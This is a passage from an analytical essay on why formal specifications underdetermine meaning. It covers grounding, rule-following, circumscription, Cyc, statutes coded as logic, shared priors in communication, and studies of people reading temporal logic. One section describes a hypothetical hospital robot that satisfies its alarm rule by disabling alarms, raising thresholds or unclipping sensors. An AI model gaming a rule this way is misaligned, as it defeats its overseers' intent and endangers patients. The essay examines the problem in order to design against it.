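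Supporters can reply that a world model doesn't have to be accurate in every detail. It can be deliberately pessimistic, for example by assuming that one call in 500 fails, and the system can switch to a simpler backup if events diverge from the model's predictions. This is a good answer for a telephone network, because engineers can count its failures. But for a new virus, a model pessimistic enough to be trustworthy might rule out almost everything useful the AI could do.

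## What a formula leaves unsaid

Even an accurate world model has to be about alarms and nurses, and the formulas alone don't guarantee that.

### What ties a symbol to the world

A formula constrains its basic symbols only through their relations to one another. In the small ward with two alarms and two nurses, somebody called Anna after alarm a₁ and Ben after alarm a₂. If we swap Anna with a₁ and Ben with a₂ throughout the interpretation, the formula keeps the same truth value.

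| Symbol | Ordinary interpretation | Swapped interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | a₁, a₂ | Anna, Ben |
| Nurse | Anna, Ben | a₁, a₂ |
| CalledAfter | (Anna, a₁), (Ben, a₂) | (a₁, Anna), (a₂, Ben) |

The any-nurse formula is true in both columns, and the same-nurse formula is false in both. Every other formula built from these symbols also keeps its truth value, because the swap preserves all the relations. Adding "no nurse is an alarm" doesn't rule out either column, since it is true in both.

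The philosopher Hilary Putnam made this kind of swap famous. PhilPapers' *The Model Theoretic Argument* describes a version in which "cat" applies to cats*, which might be cherries. An obvious reply is that causes fix what words stand for, so "alarm" means whatever sets off the sensor. Putnam answered that this is just more theory, because it adds a sentence, and a swap can reinterpret "sets off" and "sensor" too. He used the absurd result to argue against a view of how language relates to a mind-independent world, not to conclude that nobody can talk about cats.

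*Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984) gives the best reply. It argues that an interpretation must conform to a constraint on reference itself, not just make a sentence stating that constraint come out true. For example, the wire between a sensor and a computer carries its signal whether or not anyone has described it. Lewis favours the constraint that some things are more eligible to be meant than others, because their boundaries follow real differences in nature. Silver things are a better candidate than green things, and both are far better than an object made up of his coffee, some ink, a sparrow and his left shoe. This may help settle what "silver" refers to, but it is much less clear that nature marks the boundary of "harm".

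If Lewis is right, something outside the formula secures its reference. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), asks how a machine could have this. He imagines a person trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary, where every definition leads only to more symbols. Codebreakers manage a similar task, but they already know a language and the world it describes. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) extends the point to first-order logic.

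Harnad thinks people who propose simply connecting the symbols to the world underestimate how hard it is to pick out the right things. In his solution, a system first learns from its senses which features separate horses from other animals, such as donkeys, and "horse" becomes the name of that category. It can then define further symbols in the form "an X is a Y that is Z". He suggested neural networks for the learning. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023) notes that he criticized only symbolic AI and was hopeful about a solution.

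Hospital software already links the symbol *alarm* to the world in a crude way, through a sensor that sets it to true. Anything that triggers the sensor then makes *alarm* true, and that may include a test button or a faulty wire.

### Obeying the rule by silencing the alarm

Even if *alarm* tracks alarms perfectly, a robot can satisfy "every alarm gets a call within 60 seconds" by switching the alarms off. An agent that maximises its chance of satisfying the rule may choose this option, which is called vacuous satisfaction. With 100 alarms a night and a telephone network that fails on 1 in 1,000 calls, a robot that disables the alarms never breaks the rule, while one that leaves them on and tries to call about each one breaks it on nearly 10% of nights.

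The hospital could add that the alarms must stay switched on, but the robot could then raise the heart rate at which they sound. If the hospital also forbids changing that threshold, the robot could unclip the sensors from the patients. Each new clause blocks one trick, and somebody has to think of the trick before writing the clause.

Engineers test for vacuous satisfaction by replacing *call* in the rule with something that is always false, which turns the rule into "there is never an alarm". If the system also satisfies that rule, the calls made no difference. The test is good at finding rules that a design can never trigger. But an uneventful night and a night when the robot disabled the alarms both pass the altered rule, and telling them apart requires judging what would have happened if the robot had left the alarms alone.

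Another remedy is to write the rule about patients, requiring that a nurse come whenever a patient's heart stops. That removes the reward for silencing alarms, provided the system has another way to detect that a heart has stopped. On a real ward, the simplest solution is probably to deny the robot access to the alarms, though a designer can only block access to things she expects it to misuse.

### Rules without a complete list of exceptions

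An honest robot has a related difficulty, which John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, called the qualification problem. A rule about using a rowboat to cross a river has to require unbroken oars and rowlocks that fit each other. However many conditions the writer adds, somebody can think of another. McCarthy illustrated this with a puzzle in which missionaries and cannibals must cross a river in a small boat. He imagined a dunce who objects to the solution because the boat might leak, and then because a sea monster might swallow it.

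"If the software pages a nurse on duty, she comes" has the same weakness. Her pager may have a flat battery, or she may be stuck in a lift. McCarthy's proposal, circumscription, replaces the endless list with a single catch-all condition:

∀x (Page(x) & ¬Abnormal(x) → Answered(x))

The program then considers only the interpretations in which as few things as possible are abnormal. If it has no information that anything is wrong with tonight's page, it concludes that a nurse will answer. If someone adds that the battery is flat and that a flat battery makes a page abnormal, the program withdraws that conclusion. It couldn't do this in ordinary logic, where a new premise never cancels a conclusion that already followed.

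So a writer can state a useful rule without listing every exception. But someone still has to specify what makes a page abnormal, and the method can't always choose between explanations. Suppose that pages normally reach the pager, that nurses who receive a page normally come, and that tonight a page went out and nobody came. At least one assumption failed. Either failure would explain the result, so minimising abnormality doesn't show which occurred. The method also assumes that all is well until someone reports otherwise. That suits a puzzle about a river, but a hospital might prefer to assume that a pager is broken until someone has checked it.

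### New cases for old words

People can recognise McCarthy's exceptions as exceptions, but sometimes a case arises where they can't say whether a word applies at all. The philosopher Friedrich Waismann called this possibility open texture in 1945. He asked what we would say of an animal that looked and behaved like a cat but grew to a gigantic size, or came back to life after dying, since nobody has a rule ready for such cases. He distinguished open texture from vagueness because a more exact definition can remove vagueness, but no definition covers every possibility in advance. If a hospital wrote its alarm rule before smartwatches existed, its staff might be unable to say whether a patient's own watch, buzzing because her heart is racing, counts as an alarm.

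The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to a rule that bans vehicles from a park. A car is clearly a vehicle, but a bicycle, roller skates or a child's toy car may or may not be. Part of Hart's point was that legislators who never thought about toy cars haven't decided whether children's fun matters more than quiet, so whoever applies the rule must decide. His critic Lon Fuller thought that even clear cases depend on the rule's purpose. If local patriots want to put a working army truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, the truck is certainly a vehicle, but the ban probably wasn't meant to cover it.

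If a programmer defines "vehicle" by a list, the program will always give a definite answer, but its answer for Fuller's truck may be wrong. McCarthy suggested that a program should instead be able to use a word like "murder" without being able to decide every case, and should report when it can't decide. This is attractive for AI systems because they can ask about hard cases. But it works only if the system recognises that a case is hard, and Fuller's truck looks like an easy one.

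Some supporters of logical drafting don't claim to have removed the problem. *When logic lays down the law* (2018) proposes that logicians write legal texts themselves, but only on clearly bounded subjects where people can, and want to, remove the ambiguity.

### Plus and quus

Arithmetic looks safe from all this. In his 1982 book on Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that it isn't. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. Asked for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", defined as follows:

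x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum she has ever done fits both rules. If she meant quus, she should now answer 5. She could explain that adding means counting two heaps together, but the sceptic can reinterpret "counting" in the same way.

She might reply that she was always disposed to say 125. Kripke objects that her dispositions don't settle what she ought to say, because a person's dispositions are finite and include mistakes. Someone who regularly forgets to carry the one is adding badly, not doing some other operation correctly.

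A machine doesn't settle which rule is being followed either. A simple eight-bit adder starts again at 0 after 255, so it gives 1 for 200 + 57. It could be adding wrongly or doing clock-style arithmetic correctly, depending on what its designers wanted, and no test with sums up to 255 would show the difference. Harnad, citing Wittgenstein, distinguishes following an explicit rule from merely behaving in accordance with one, as a thermostat does when it turns on the furnace below 70 degrees. Kripke's sceptic would accept the distinction but ask how the machine, or anyone, should read the explicit rule.

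In Kripke's own account, a person counts as adding if her answers agree with those of her community. Lewis's idea of eligibility suggests a different reply, that addition is a more natural thing to mean than quus. Other readers of Wittgenstein reject the demand for an interpretation at each step and say that training in a shared practice is enough. None of these philosophers thinks the answer is 5, but all the replies rely on something other than the written rule. The problem is practical for a machine that learns from examples, because any finite set of examples fits many rules, and the machine may not share people's expectations about which one is meant.

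### Cyc and the attempt to write everything down

The longest attempt to write down the background that formulas depend on but leave unstated is Cyc, a project led by the AI researcher Doug Lenat. According to *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), writing Cyc's tens of millions of rules and assertions by hand took four decades and 2,000 person-years. The rules and assertions are in CycL, a logical language that can also express statements about other statements.

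To find out what was missing, Cyc's staff read random pieces of text and looked for places where the writer relied on the reader's common sense. If someone leads a horse into a barn "while its head was still wet", readers know that "its" refers to the horse, and that it would refer to the barn if "head" were changed to "roof", because horses have heads and barns have roofs. The staff wrote down such facts in the most general form they could, so "horses have heads" became "animals have heads". A single rule about biological classification spared them from writing roughly a hundred million separate statements like "no moose is a mouse".

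In another example from Lenat and Marcus, people use the same sort of knowledge to understand that all Swedes have the same king but not the same mother.

Nearly everything in Cyc is true only by default. Even "each person has an older biological mother" must have had exceptions, or there would already have been infinitely many people. Cyc therefore produces arguments for and against an answer instead of proofs, and gives priority to the more specific ones. To reason faster, Cyc came to rely on more than 1,100 specialised reasoning programs. Its general theorem prover had timed out on over a million queries in a row, so the team switched it off about ten years before the paper.

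Lenat, who led the Cyc project, and Marcus concluded that Cyc's knowledge was "often not deep and broad enough" and proposed combining it with language models. The models would draft statements in CycL, and Cyc would correct those statements and check the models' claims. An early trial with GPT-3 amazed the Cyc team at first, but they then noticed that its formula described a date as touching a blue object. According to *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning* (2025), the response to Cyc outside Lenat's company was lukewarm, possibly because the system was closed.

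Lenat and Marcus worried that language models would miss whatever is too obvious for anyone to write down, for example that people believe cats can breathe. Models have still learned a great deal of common sense from text, without anyone listing it. But nobody can read through what they learned and check it, whereas Cyc can give the source of every rule it used.

### Putting a statute into logic

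Statutes are a more promising subject than common sense, because legislators have already written down the rules and often defined the terms. In *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*, Sergot, Sadri and colleagues (1986) translated a large part of the 1981 act into Prolog, a programming language that draws conclusions from if-then rules. They chose an act that was fairly self-contained and that court decisions had not yet complicated when they began in 1983.

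"The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program" left vague terms undefined. The program could give an answer such as "Peter is a citizen, if he is of good character" and leave the user to judge his character. Other problems emerged only while the rules were being written. The first rules treated being someone's parent as permanent. But later sections of the act state that a man is the father only of his legitimate children, and that a child can become legitimate when the parents marry. So "x is a parent of y" had to become "x is a parent of y on date z", and every rule that mentioned parents had to change.

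The act also covers newborn babies found abandoned in the United Kingdom, who count as citizens unless someone shows that they don't qualify. The program needed a start date for their citizenship, but the act doesn't state one. Sergot and colleagues thought the logical conclusion was the date of birth, but an abandoned baby's date of birth may be unknown. They used the date of discovery instead and explained that this was an approximation.

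To handle "unless", the program assumes that anything it can't prove is false. This fits the rule for abandoned babies, because a baby with no evidence of a foreign birth counts as born in the country. Under another rule, the same assumption could leave someone without citizenship because a document was lost. COHUBICOL, a research project on computational law, records the team's defence that the assumption is safe where legislation lists every case in which a condition holds, as it often does.

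Sergot and colleagues found fewer ambiguities than they expected, and could usually identify the intended reading easily. That is encouraging, but they worked as one team, so the project couldn't show whether other people would have chosen the same readings.

### One law, several programs

Researchers now question the long-held assumption that putting law into code is largely a matter of literal translation, according to *From Rules as Code to Mindset Strategies and Aligned Interpretive Approaches* (Burdon, Huggins and colleagues, 2024). An Australian experiment tested this assumption directly in late 2020. Three legally trained research assistants separately encoded four sections of the Copyright Act. The following week, they spent two hours agreeing on definitions of the key terms and then separately encoded three other sections.

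For each pair of coders, the researchers divided the number of items they shared by the average number the two had written. They did this for the basic statements, such as "is a person", and for the rules built from them. Then they tidied up spelling, tense and formatting and compared the coders again.

| | Basic statements shared | Rules shared |
|---|---|---|
| First week, as written | 4.27% | 0% |
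| First week, tidied | 39.62% | 16.85% |
| Second week, as written | 57.64% | 1.01% |
| Second week, tidied | 84.86% | 38.72% |

The untidied figures exaggerate the disagreement because they also count differences in spelling. Even the tidied figures can count equivalent rules as different. For example, one coder may write "if A or B, then C", while another writes two rules, "if A, then C" and "if B, then C". Three people are also too few to represent other coders. The sections changed between the weeks, so the meeting may not explain all of the improvement.

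Some differences between the encodings affected their legal meaning. The act allows fair use of a work for "research or study", which one coder made a single condition and another split in two. An Australian court had considered research and study separately. The act also lists matters to which a decision-maker "shall" have regard. One of the three coders encoded these as ordinary statements instead of obligations.

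A simpler rule produced an even wider spread. Robohub describes an experiment by Lisa Shay, Woodrow Hartzog and two colleagues, who asked 52 programmers to automate speed limit enforcement, each working alone with speed readings from an hour-long commute. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Strict-ish liability?* reports that the programs issued anywhere from no tickets at all to a ticket for every sensor reading above the limit. Suppose a sensor takes a reading every second and the car exceeds the limit for three stretches of 20 seconds. A program that tickets every reading issues 60 tickets, one that tickets each stretch issues 3, and one that allows drivers a small margin may issue none. The speed limit doesn't specify which is right, because the people who set it expected police officers to enforce it and never had to decide.

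Each of these programs is exact, and anyone who can read it can find the line that decides whether a ticket covers one reading or a whole stretch, though the statute has no such line. Sergot and colleagues thought that much of the benefit of writing rules in logic came from exposing choices like this, even if no computer ever ran the result. Cristani, Governatori and colleagues (2025), in *Explainability by design*, similarly treat the process of turning legal text into coded rules as an implicit explanation of the rules.

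The Australian coders went further and marked terms that needed human interpretation, such as "reporting news", with an asterisk. This works only for choices the coder notices. Someone who thinks of "research or study" as one activity will write one condition without realizing she has made a choice, and it becomes visible only when someone compares her version with one that has two conditions.

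## Shared priors and how much must be said

The Australian coders wrote different programs from the same statute, partly because each expected its words to mean something slightly different. A writer can keep a message short only if the reader already expects roughly what the writer has in mind.

### What the speaker could have said instead

The philosopher Paul Grice argued in 1975 that listeners assume speakers are cooperating and use that assumption to work out what they mean. A cooperative speaker tells the truth, gives as much information as the listener needs, stays relevant and doesn't waste words. If a ward manager reports that some of the alarms worked, her staff infer that others failed, because otherwise she would have said "all".

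The rational speech act model expresses this reasoning mathematically. *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework* (Scontras, Tessler and Franke, 2021) explains it using a game with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. The speaker has one of them in mind and may say only "blue", "green", "square" or "circle".

The model starts with an imaginary listener who takes words literally. This listener hears "blue" and assigns a probability of 1/2 each to the blue square and the blue circle. The speaker chooses among the words that fit her object, using each word in proportion to the chance that the literal listener would pick the right object after hearing it. For the blue circle, "circle" always works and "blue" works half the time, so she says "circle" twice as often as "blue".

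| Object the speaker means | "blue" | "green" | "square" | "circle" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue square | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Blue circle | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 2/3 |
| Green square | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

A pragmatic listener reasons backwards from these probabilities. For each object, he multiplies its prior by the chance that the speaker would have used the word he heard, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If he thinks all three objects equally likely beforehand, only the speaker's chances of saying "blue" matter. These are 1/2 for the blue square and 1/3 for the blue circle, which rescale to 0.6 and 0.4. He favours the square because a speaker who meant the circle would probably have said "circle".

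Now suppose the speaker behaves in the same way, but the listener's priors are 0.2 for the blue square, 0.6 for the blue circle and 0.2 for the green square. On hearing "blue", he gets 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.1 for the blue square and 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.2 for the blue circle, so the circle has a probability of 0.2/0.3 = 2/3. His best guess has changed, although the word and the reasoning are the same. After hearing "blue", he will favor the circle whenever its prior is more than 1.5 times the square's.

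A speaker who meant the blue square and knew about this prior could say "square" instead of "blue", and the listener would assign the right object a probability of 0.6. If she didn't know about the prior, she would have no reason to avoid "blue".

### How well the model fits people

Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, tested the model online with people who each saw one set of objects. To measure the prior, they told one group that a speaker had used an unknown word and asked them to bet on which object it referred to. Another group made the same bet about a real word, such as "blue". The model's predictions correlated with this second group's average bets at 0.99, or at 0.87 without the cases where the model predicted 0 or 100%.

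That is weaker evidence than it looks that people reason about what the speaker could have said. In *Reevaluating pragmatic reasoning in language games*, Sikos, Venhuizen and colleagues (2021) found that few of the test's items required such reasoning. In about a third of the items, the word fitted only one object, and in about 40%, reasoning could not separate the candidates. Across three new experiments, the model predicted listeners' choices no better than a simpler one that combined the literal meaning with the prior.

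They also report an earlier replication with a green circle, a green square and a blue circle. People who saw an unknown word chose these 12%, 30% and 58% of the time. Using those figures as priors, we can calculate each model's prediction for how often people choose the green circle, the object that pragmatic reasoning favours.

| Word | Literal meaning and prior | Rational speech act model | What people chose |
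|---|---|---|---|
| "green" | 29% | 38% | 64% |
| "circle" | 17% | 24% | 35% |

Here people leaned towards the green circle more than either model predicts. But most of those who heard "circle" still chose the blue circle, which they had favoured before hearing anything. The evidence that people use priors in these games is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they do the rest of the calculation.

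### Short words with several meanings

Piantadosi, Tily and Gibson (2011) argue in *The communicative function of ambiguity in language* that any efficient language will look ambiguous out of context. Many people instead regard ambiguity as a defect, and the linguist Noam Chomsky has cited it as evidence that language isn't well designed for communication.

Their argument uses entropy, the average number of bits needed to identify the intended meaning. If "run" is equally likely to be a noun or a verb, the listener needs 1 bit on average to tell which. Hearing "a" or "we" just before it mostly settles which it is. If the context raises the probability of one reading to 0.9, the listener needs only about 0.47 bits. Informative context lowers the entropy of the meaning on average. An efficient speaker supplies only the information that the context doesn't, so anyone who sees her words without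 the context lacks the information it provided.

Context also lets speakers reuse the easiest words. Pronouns are short and could refer to almost anyone, but listeners usually know who "she" is. Pilots, by contrast, use the longer names "Alpha" and "Bravo" instead of "A" and "B" because the short ones are easy to confuse over a noisy radio.

To test this idea, Piantadosi and colleagues looked at vocabularies. In English, German and Dutch, the word forms with the most homophones (words that share a form but have unrelated meanings) tended to be short, frequent and easy to pronounce. Reusing convenient forms would produce this pattern, but so could chance, because there are fewer possible short words. *Why do human languages have homophones?* describes how Trott and his adviser generated artificial vocabularies for five languages, with realistic word lengths and sound patterns but no pressure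 for or against homophones. The artificial vocabularies concentrated homophones in short, easily pronounced forms even more than the real ones did. Some artificial Dutch forms had more than 100 homophones, while real ones had three or four at most.

So real languages seem to limit how many unrelated meanings one form can have, and the vocabulary evidence for the theory is weak. The argument from entropy doesn't depend on that evidence, but it does depend on the assumption, stated by Piantadosi and colleagues, that speaker and listener have the same or very similar probabilities in mind and use context equally well.

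### When the priors differ

Two people with identical priors could use a very short code. They could rank every possible thought by probability and send only the rank of the one they mean, with "1" for the most likely. But if the receiver ranks two thoughts in the opposite order, he will misunderstand both without knowing it.

In *Compression without a common prior*, Juba, Kalai and colleagues asked how much longer a message must be for the receiver to understand it when his prior differs from the sender's. The sender has a prior p over messages, and the receiver has a prior q. She doesn't know q, but she knows a number α such that p and q differ by at most a factor of α on any message. If α is 2 and she gives a message probability 0.2, he gives it a probability between 0.1 and 0.4.

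The sender and receiver also share a randomly generated dictionary. For every message, it lists one string of 1 bit, one of 2 bits, one of 3 bits and so on. Longer strings stand for fewer messages. The receiver looks up all the messages listed with the string he receives and picks the one he thinks most likely. The sender uses the shortest string for which her own prior makes the intended message more than α² times as probable as any other message with that string.

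The factor is α² because the receiver's prior can be lower than hers on the intended message and higher on a rival. Suppose α is 2, and the sender gives the intended message 0.6 and a rival 0.2. The receiver might give them 0.3 and 0.4 and choose the rival. If she gives the rival only 0.1, he can give it at most 0.2, and the intended message gets at least 0.3 from him. In general, for an intended message m and a rival m′ with the same string:

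q(m) ≥ p(m)/α > α × p(m′) ≥ q(m′)

The receiver therefore always decodes correctly. Juba and colleagues prove that the average length is at most H(p) + 2 log₂ α + 2 bits, where H(p) is the entropy of the sender's prior.

Suppose a hospital can send a software supplier any of about a trillion instructions, so that numbering them would take 40 bits per instruction. The hospital considers some much more likely than others, so its prior has an entropy of only 10 bits. The supplier's prior differs from the hospital's by a factor of at most 8. Since log₂ 8 is 3, an instruction takes at most 10 + (2 × 3) + 2 = 18 bits on average. Each doubling of that factor adds 2 bits, so a factor of 16 would raise the limit to 20 bits.

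An unambiguous code, in which each string stands for the same message whatever the two parties expect, can't benefit from their expectations in this way. Juba and colleagues prove that with N possible messages, at least one needs log₂ N − 1 bits on average, even when both parties are already certain of it. In the hospital's case, that is about 39 bits for something everyone knows. A formal language similarly needs extra symbols so that its meaning won't depend on the reader. The any-nurse formula uses symbols to state which quantifier comes first, even for a supplier who would have guessed correctly.

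### What makes the mismatch cheaper

Braverman and Juba (2018) proved in *The Price of Uncertain Priors in Source Coding* that the extra 2 log₂ α bits are nearly unavoidable if the receiver must never make a mistake. If the receiver may fail with probability ε, the sender needs only log₂ α + log₂(1/ε) + 1 bits beyond the entropy. With α = 1,024 and a 1% error rate, that is about 17.6 extra bits instead of 22. With α = 8, the same error rate requires 10.6 extra bits, more than the 8 that the error-free scheme needs, so tolerating rare errors saves nothing when the priors are close.

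The overhead falls further if the receiver can reply and tell the sender when to stop. It is then roughly the relative entropy of the two priors, which is never more than log₂ α and may be much less. Relative entropy is another name for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures the translation gap in the crossover theorem. Suppose the hospital gives the same-nurse reading a probability of 0.8 and the any-nurse reading 0.2, while the supplier gives them 0.1 and 0.9. The relative entropy is then about 2 bits, while 2 log₂ α is 6.

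Repeated communication helps too, because the receiver can learn which messages the sender tends to send. Braverman and Juba note that as the number of messages grows, the average message length can approach the entropy again. This supports Brooker's claim that specification is a loop in which later requests can be short.

These results depend on conditions that real instructions often don't meet. If the receiver gives the intended message no probability at all, no value of α covers the difference. The pump engineers were close to this case, because they never thought of an average water level. The sender also has to know α. Juba and colleagues suggest that computers could start with a low guess and retry with a higher one if a checksum showed that the document had arrived wrongly, but a hospital has no similar way to check that its intended meaning was understood. The mathematics also treats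 all errors as equally serious. Juba and colleagues contrast a harmless ambiguity in a reference letter with the sentence "you would be lucky to get him to work for you", where the wrong reading could lose someone a job.

The scheme also assumes a shared dictionary. A theorem by the economist Robert Aumann implies that two people with the same prior can't keep disagreeing once their conclusions are common knowledge. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) shows that this fails if the two people interpret the same statement differently. Two engineers with the same prior can therefore still disagree if they differ about what counts as an alarm.

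### The machine behind a program

A program's length also depends on what the machine already contains, even though a computer doesn't guess what the programmer had in mind. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string x on a machine U, written K_U(x), is the length of the shortest program that makes U print x. For any one string x, a designer can reduce K_U(x) to one bit by building U to print x on a one-bit command.

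The invariance theorem limits how much the choice of machine matters. If U is a universal machine, one that can imitate any other, then for every machine V there is a constant c such that, for every string x,

K_U(x) ≤ K_V(x) + c

The proof uses an interpreter, a program that makes U behave like V. When U runs the interpreter followed by any program for V, it produces the same output as V would. The constant c is the interpreter's length, so it doesn't depend on x.

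If the interpreter takes 50,000 bits, a string whose shortest program on V is 10 million bits long needs a program at most 0.5% longer on U. For a string that takes 200 bits on V, the theorem guarantees only that U needs no more than 50,200 bits, nearly all of them for the interpreter. The choice of machine therefore hardly matters for very long strings. The theorem is often cited as if this were true in general, but most instructions are too short for that conclusion to apply.

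The Wolfram Language expression for the mass of Jupiter is a few words long because Wolfram's program and database are on the receiving machine. Someone sending the request to a machine without them would also have to send the relevant parts. Unlike the receiver in the compression scheme, a machine without the right interpreter usually fails obviously. But if two machines accept the same text and define `City` differently, both will run it without reporting an error.

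This constant is related to α. A common prior based on program length gives each string a weight of 2^(−K), where K is the string's complexity, so simpler strings count as more likely. If two machines can each imitate the other with an interpreter of at most c bits, their weights for any string differ by a factor of at most 2^c. The base-2 logarithm of that factor is c, the limit on the interpreter's length.

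### Starting with almost nothing in common

The Dutch mathematician Hans Freudenthal tried to write for readers who shared no language, history or kind of body with the sender. In 1960 he published Lincos, a language for radio messages to intelligent beings elsewhere in the universe. It begins with pulses that stand for numbers, and introduces signs such as "equals" and "greater than" through many examples. It moves from arithmetic to logic and then to time, which it teaches with signals that last as long as the message states.

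Freudenthal then introduced behaviour through short scenes in which characters set each other problems. In one, a character asks for x such that 4x = 10, and another answers 10/4. The answer is correct, but the first character calls it bad and approves only when the other gives 5/2. The reader is supposed to learn that "bad" differs from "false".

Lincos therefore relies on its readers already having a good deal in common with us. They must notice pulses, count them, guess that someone is trying to teach them, and generalise from examples as people do. The last requirement is demanding, because any finite set of sums fits quus as well as plus. A reader could also conclude from the 10/4 scene that "bad" means "unsimplified", or that the first character is in charge. More examples can rule out particular mistakes, but Freudenthal had no alien readers to test, so he could not find out which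 mistakes they would make.

Oded Goldreich, Brendan Juba and Madhu Sudan developed a theory of communication that doesn't require the two sides to agree on meanings. In their goal-oriented approach, communication succeeds if it achieves the user's goal. For example, someone with an unfamiliar printer could try one command language after another until a page printed correctly. Juba and Sudan had earlier shown that such a search can work with any sufficiently helpful partner, provided the user can reliably tell whether she has succeeded.

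The search can be extremely slow. If the printer responds only after receiving a particular 20-bit password, a user with no information about it may need 2²⁰ (1,048,576) attempts. Knowing half of the bits in advance would cut this to 1,024. Shared background reduces the need for trial and error, and each bit of it can halve the number of attempts.

The user must also be able to recover from failed attempts. A wasted sheet of paper doesn't matter, but a hospital can't find out how its software interprets "alarm" by trying every possibility on patients. The hospital might also not recognise the right interpretation, as on the single-nurse ward, where the any-nurse and same-nurse rules look the same.

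### What AI systems expect

Language models learn to predict text that people wrote, so they acquire detailed priors about what people are likely to write. This is plausibly why they can act on short requests in English, much as a person from the same culture would.

A model that predicts what people write may still miss what they leave out as obvious, such as the colour of a banana. Its prior, learned from millions of writers, may also be wrong for one of them. Wagner and colleagues stress that a listener must understand the particular speaker's context, knowledge and preferences to fill in omissions correctly. For example, a model may give "the nurse" its usual English meaning when on this ward it means the charge nurse.

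Companies also train models further after the models have learned to predict text, which can change the models' expectations again. Even the five OpenAI models that Zhang and colleagues compared sometimes disagreed strongly, so models that share a background and a rulebook can still interpret the same text differently.

The everyday success of short prompts is evidence that models and people share many expectations. But this evidence comes mostly from common requests, where people would soon notice a mismatch. The compression bound depends on the largest mismatch across all messages. Suppose a model's probabilities are within a factor of 1.5 of the user's on 999 requests out of 1,000. If this were true of all 1,000, about 3 extra bits would be enough. But if the user gives her meaning a probability of 0.5 on the last request and the model gives it 0.001, the mismatch factor α is 500, and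 a sender who wants to be sure of being understood every time has to allow for about 20 extra bits. An average score over the 1,000 requests would barely change.

A better test would use Frank and Goodman's design. Researchers could ask people and models to bet on what a speaker wants, before and after hearing the request, and then look for the cases where the two differ most. Even this would compare a model only with people in general, so a hospital would have to repeat the test with its own staff and rules.

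A model that can check its reading with the user doesn't need such close agreement, because a reply can easily correct a wrong guess. But it will check only if it is uncertain enough. If it gives the intended reading a probability of 0.001, it will probably go ahead without checking.

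## Experiments on how well people read formal specifications

When an instruction is unclear, an AI system could show the user a formula to confirm, but this only helps if the user can tell whether the formula is right. Many researchers assume that people can, because each symbol in a formula has a definite meaning, unlike the individual numbers in a neural network. Siu and colleagues searched for papers from 2012 to 2022 that linked temporal logic with words such as "interpretable" and "explainable", and found 25 that claimed people could interpret formal specifications. Only three cited social science research to support their approach, and none reported an experiment in which anyone other than the paper's authors tried to interpret the specifications.

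### Capture the flag

Siu and colleagues ran such an experiment with 62 adults. Most came from a pool of volunteers from the general public, and others from research groups in formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. The experiment used a grid game in which a blue agent had to reach a flag and carry it home while avoiding any red agents, which never moved. After a tutorial and practice questions, each participant judged 30 of 60 possible cases. Each case gave a starting position and a specification in signal temporal logic, and the participant had to decide whether every plan that satisfied the specification would win. There were three possible answers: valid, invalid because no plan can satisfy the specification, or invalid because the specification allows a plan that loses.

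Here is a made-up item of the same kind.

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 2 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Row 1 | blue, at home | – | red | – | flag |

At each step, blue moves one square up, down, left or right, or stays where it is. It picks up the flag on reaching it, and wins if it gets home with the flag by step 20 without ever entering red's square. The specification is:

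F[0,20] *flag* & F[0,20] *home* & G[0,20] ¬*red*

The words *flag*, *home* and *red* are each true when blue is on that square. In English, from step 0 to step 20, blue is on the flag's square at least once, on its home square at least once, and never on red's square.

The specification is invalid because it allows blue to lose. Blue starts at home, so the condition about being home is already true at step 0. Blue can then walk around red to the flag, which takes six steps, and stay there. To rule this out, the writer has to put *home* inside the "eventually" that covers the flag:

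F[0,10](*flag* & F[0,10] *home*) & G[0,20] ¬*red*

Now blue must reach the flag by step 10 and get home within 10 steps of reaching it, so every plan that satisfies the specification wins. If the first limit were 5 instead of 10, no plan could satisfy the specification, because going around red takes more than 5 steps.

Participants in the real experiment got 45% of their cases right on average. Picking one of the three answers at random would score 33%, but half the cases were valid, so someone who answered "valid" every time would have scored about 50%, better than the average participant. The scoring was strict, because participants who recognised that a specification was invalid still got the case wrong if they chose the wrong reason. Participants also differed widely in how well they did. The standard deviation of their scores was 20 percentage points, whereas chance would have produced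 only about 9 if everyone had been equally good.

### Approval and confidence

Participants were right more than half the time on valid specifications and less than half the time on specifications that allowed blue to lose. They had an approval bias, a tendency to accept a specification whether or not it is valid. Siu and colleagues suggest that people may have looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. In the made-up item, it is easy to picture blue fetching the flag and coming home. That plan satisfies every condition, but the specification is valid only if every plan that satisfies the conditions wins.

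Participants saw each specification in one of three formats: the raw formula, a text version with the symbols translated into English and each condition on its own line, or a decision tree. The format did not significantly affect accuracy, although people tended to prefer the text. Unfamiliar symbols were therefore probably not the main obstacle. In the made-up item, the loophole is just as hard to spot in the English version as in the formula.

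Complexity had no significant effect either, though errors tended to increase slightly with complexity. The specifications had 17 to 49 symbols and two to four levels of nesting, so the experiment doesn't show how well people would read pages of formulas.

Familiarity with formal methods helped only modestly (its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.28), and it didn't help people judge their own answers. The 13 participants familiar with formal methods were very confident, and about equally so whether they were right or wrong. The others were slightly more confident when they were right, but the difference was too small to be useful in practice. The hospital therefore learns very little about whether its alarm rule is correct when a reviewer says she is sure.

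### Making people show their work

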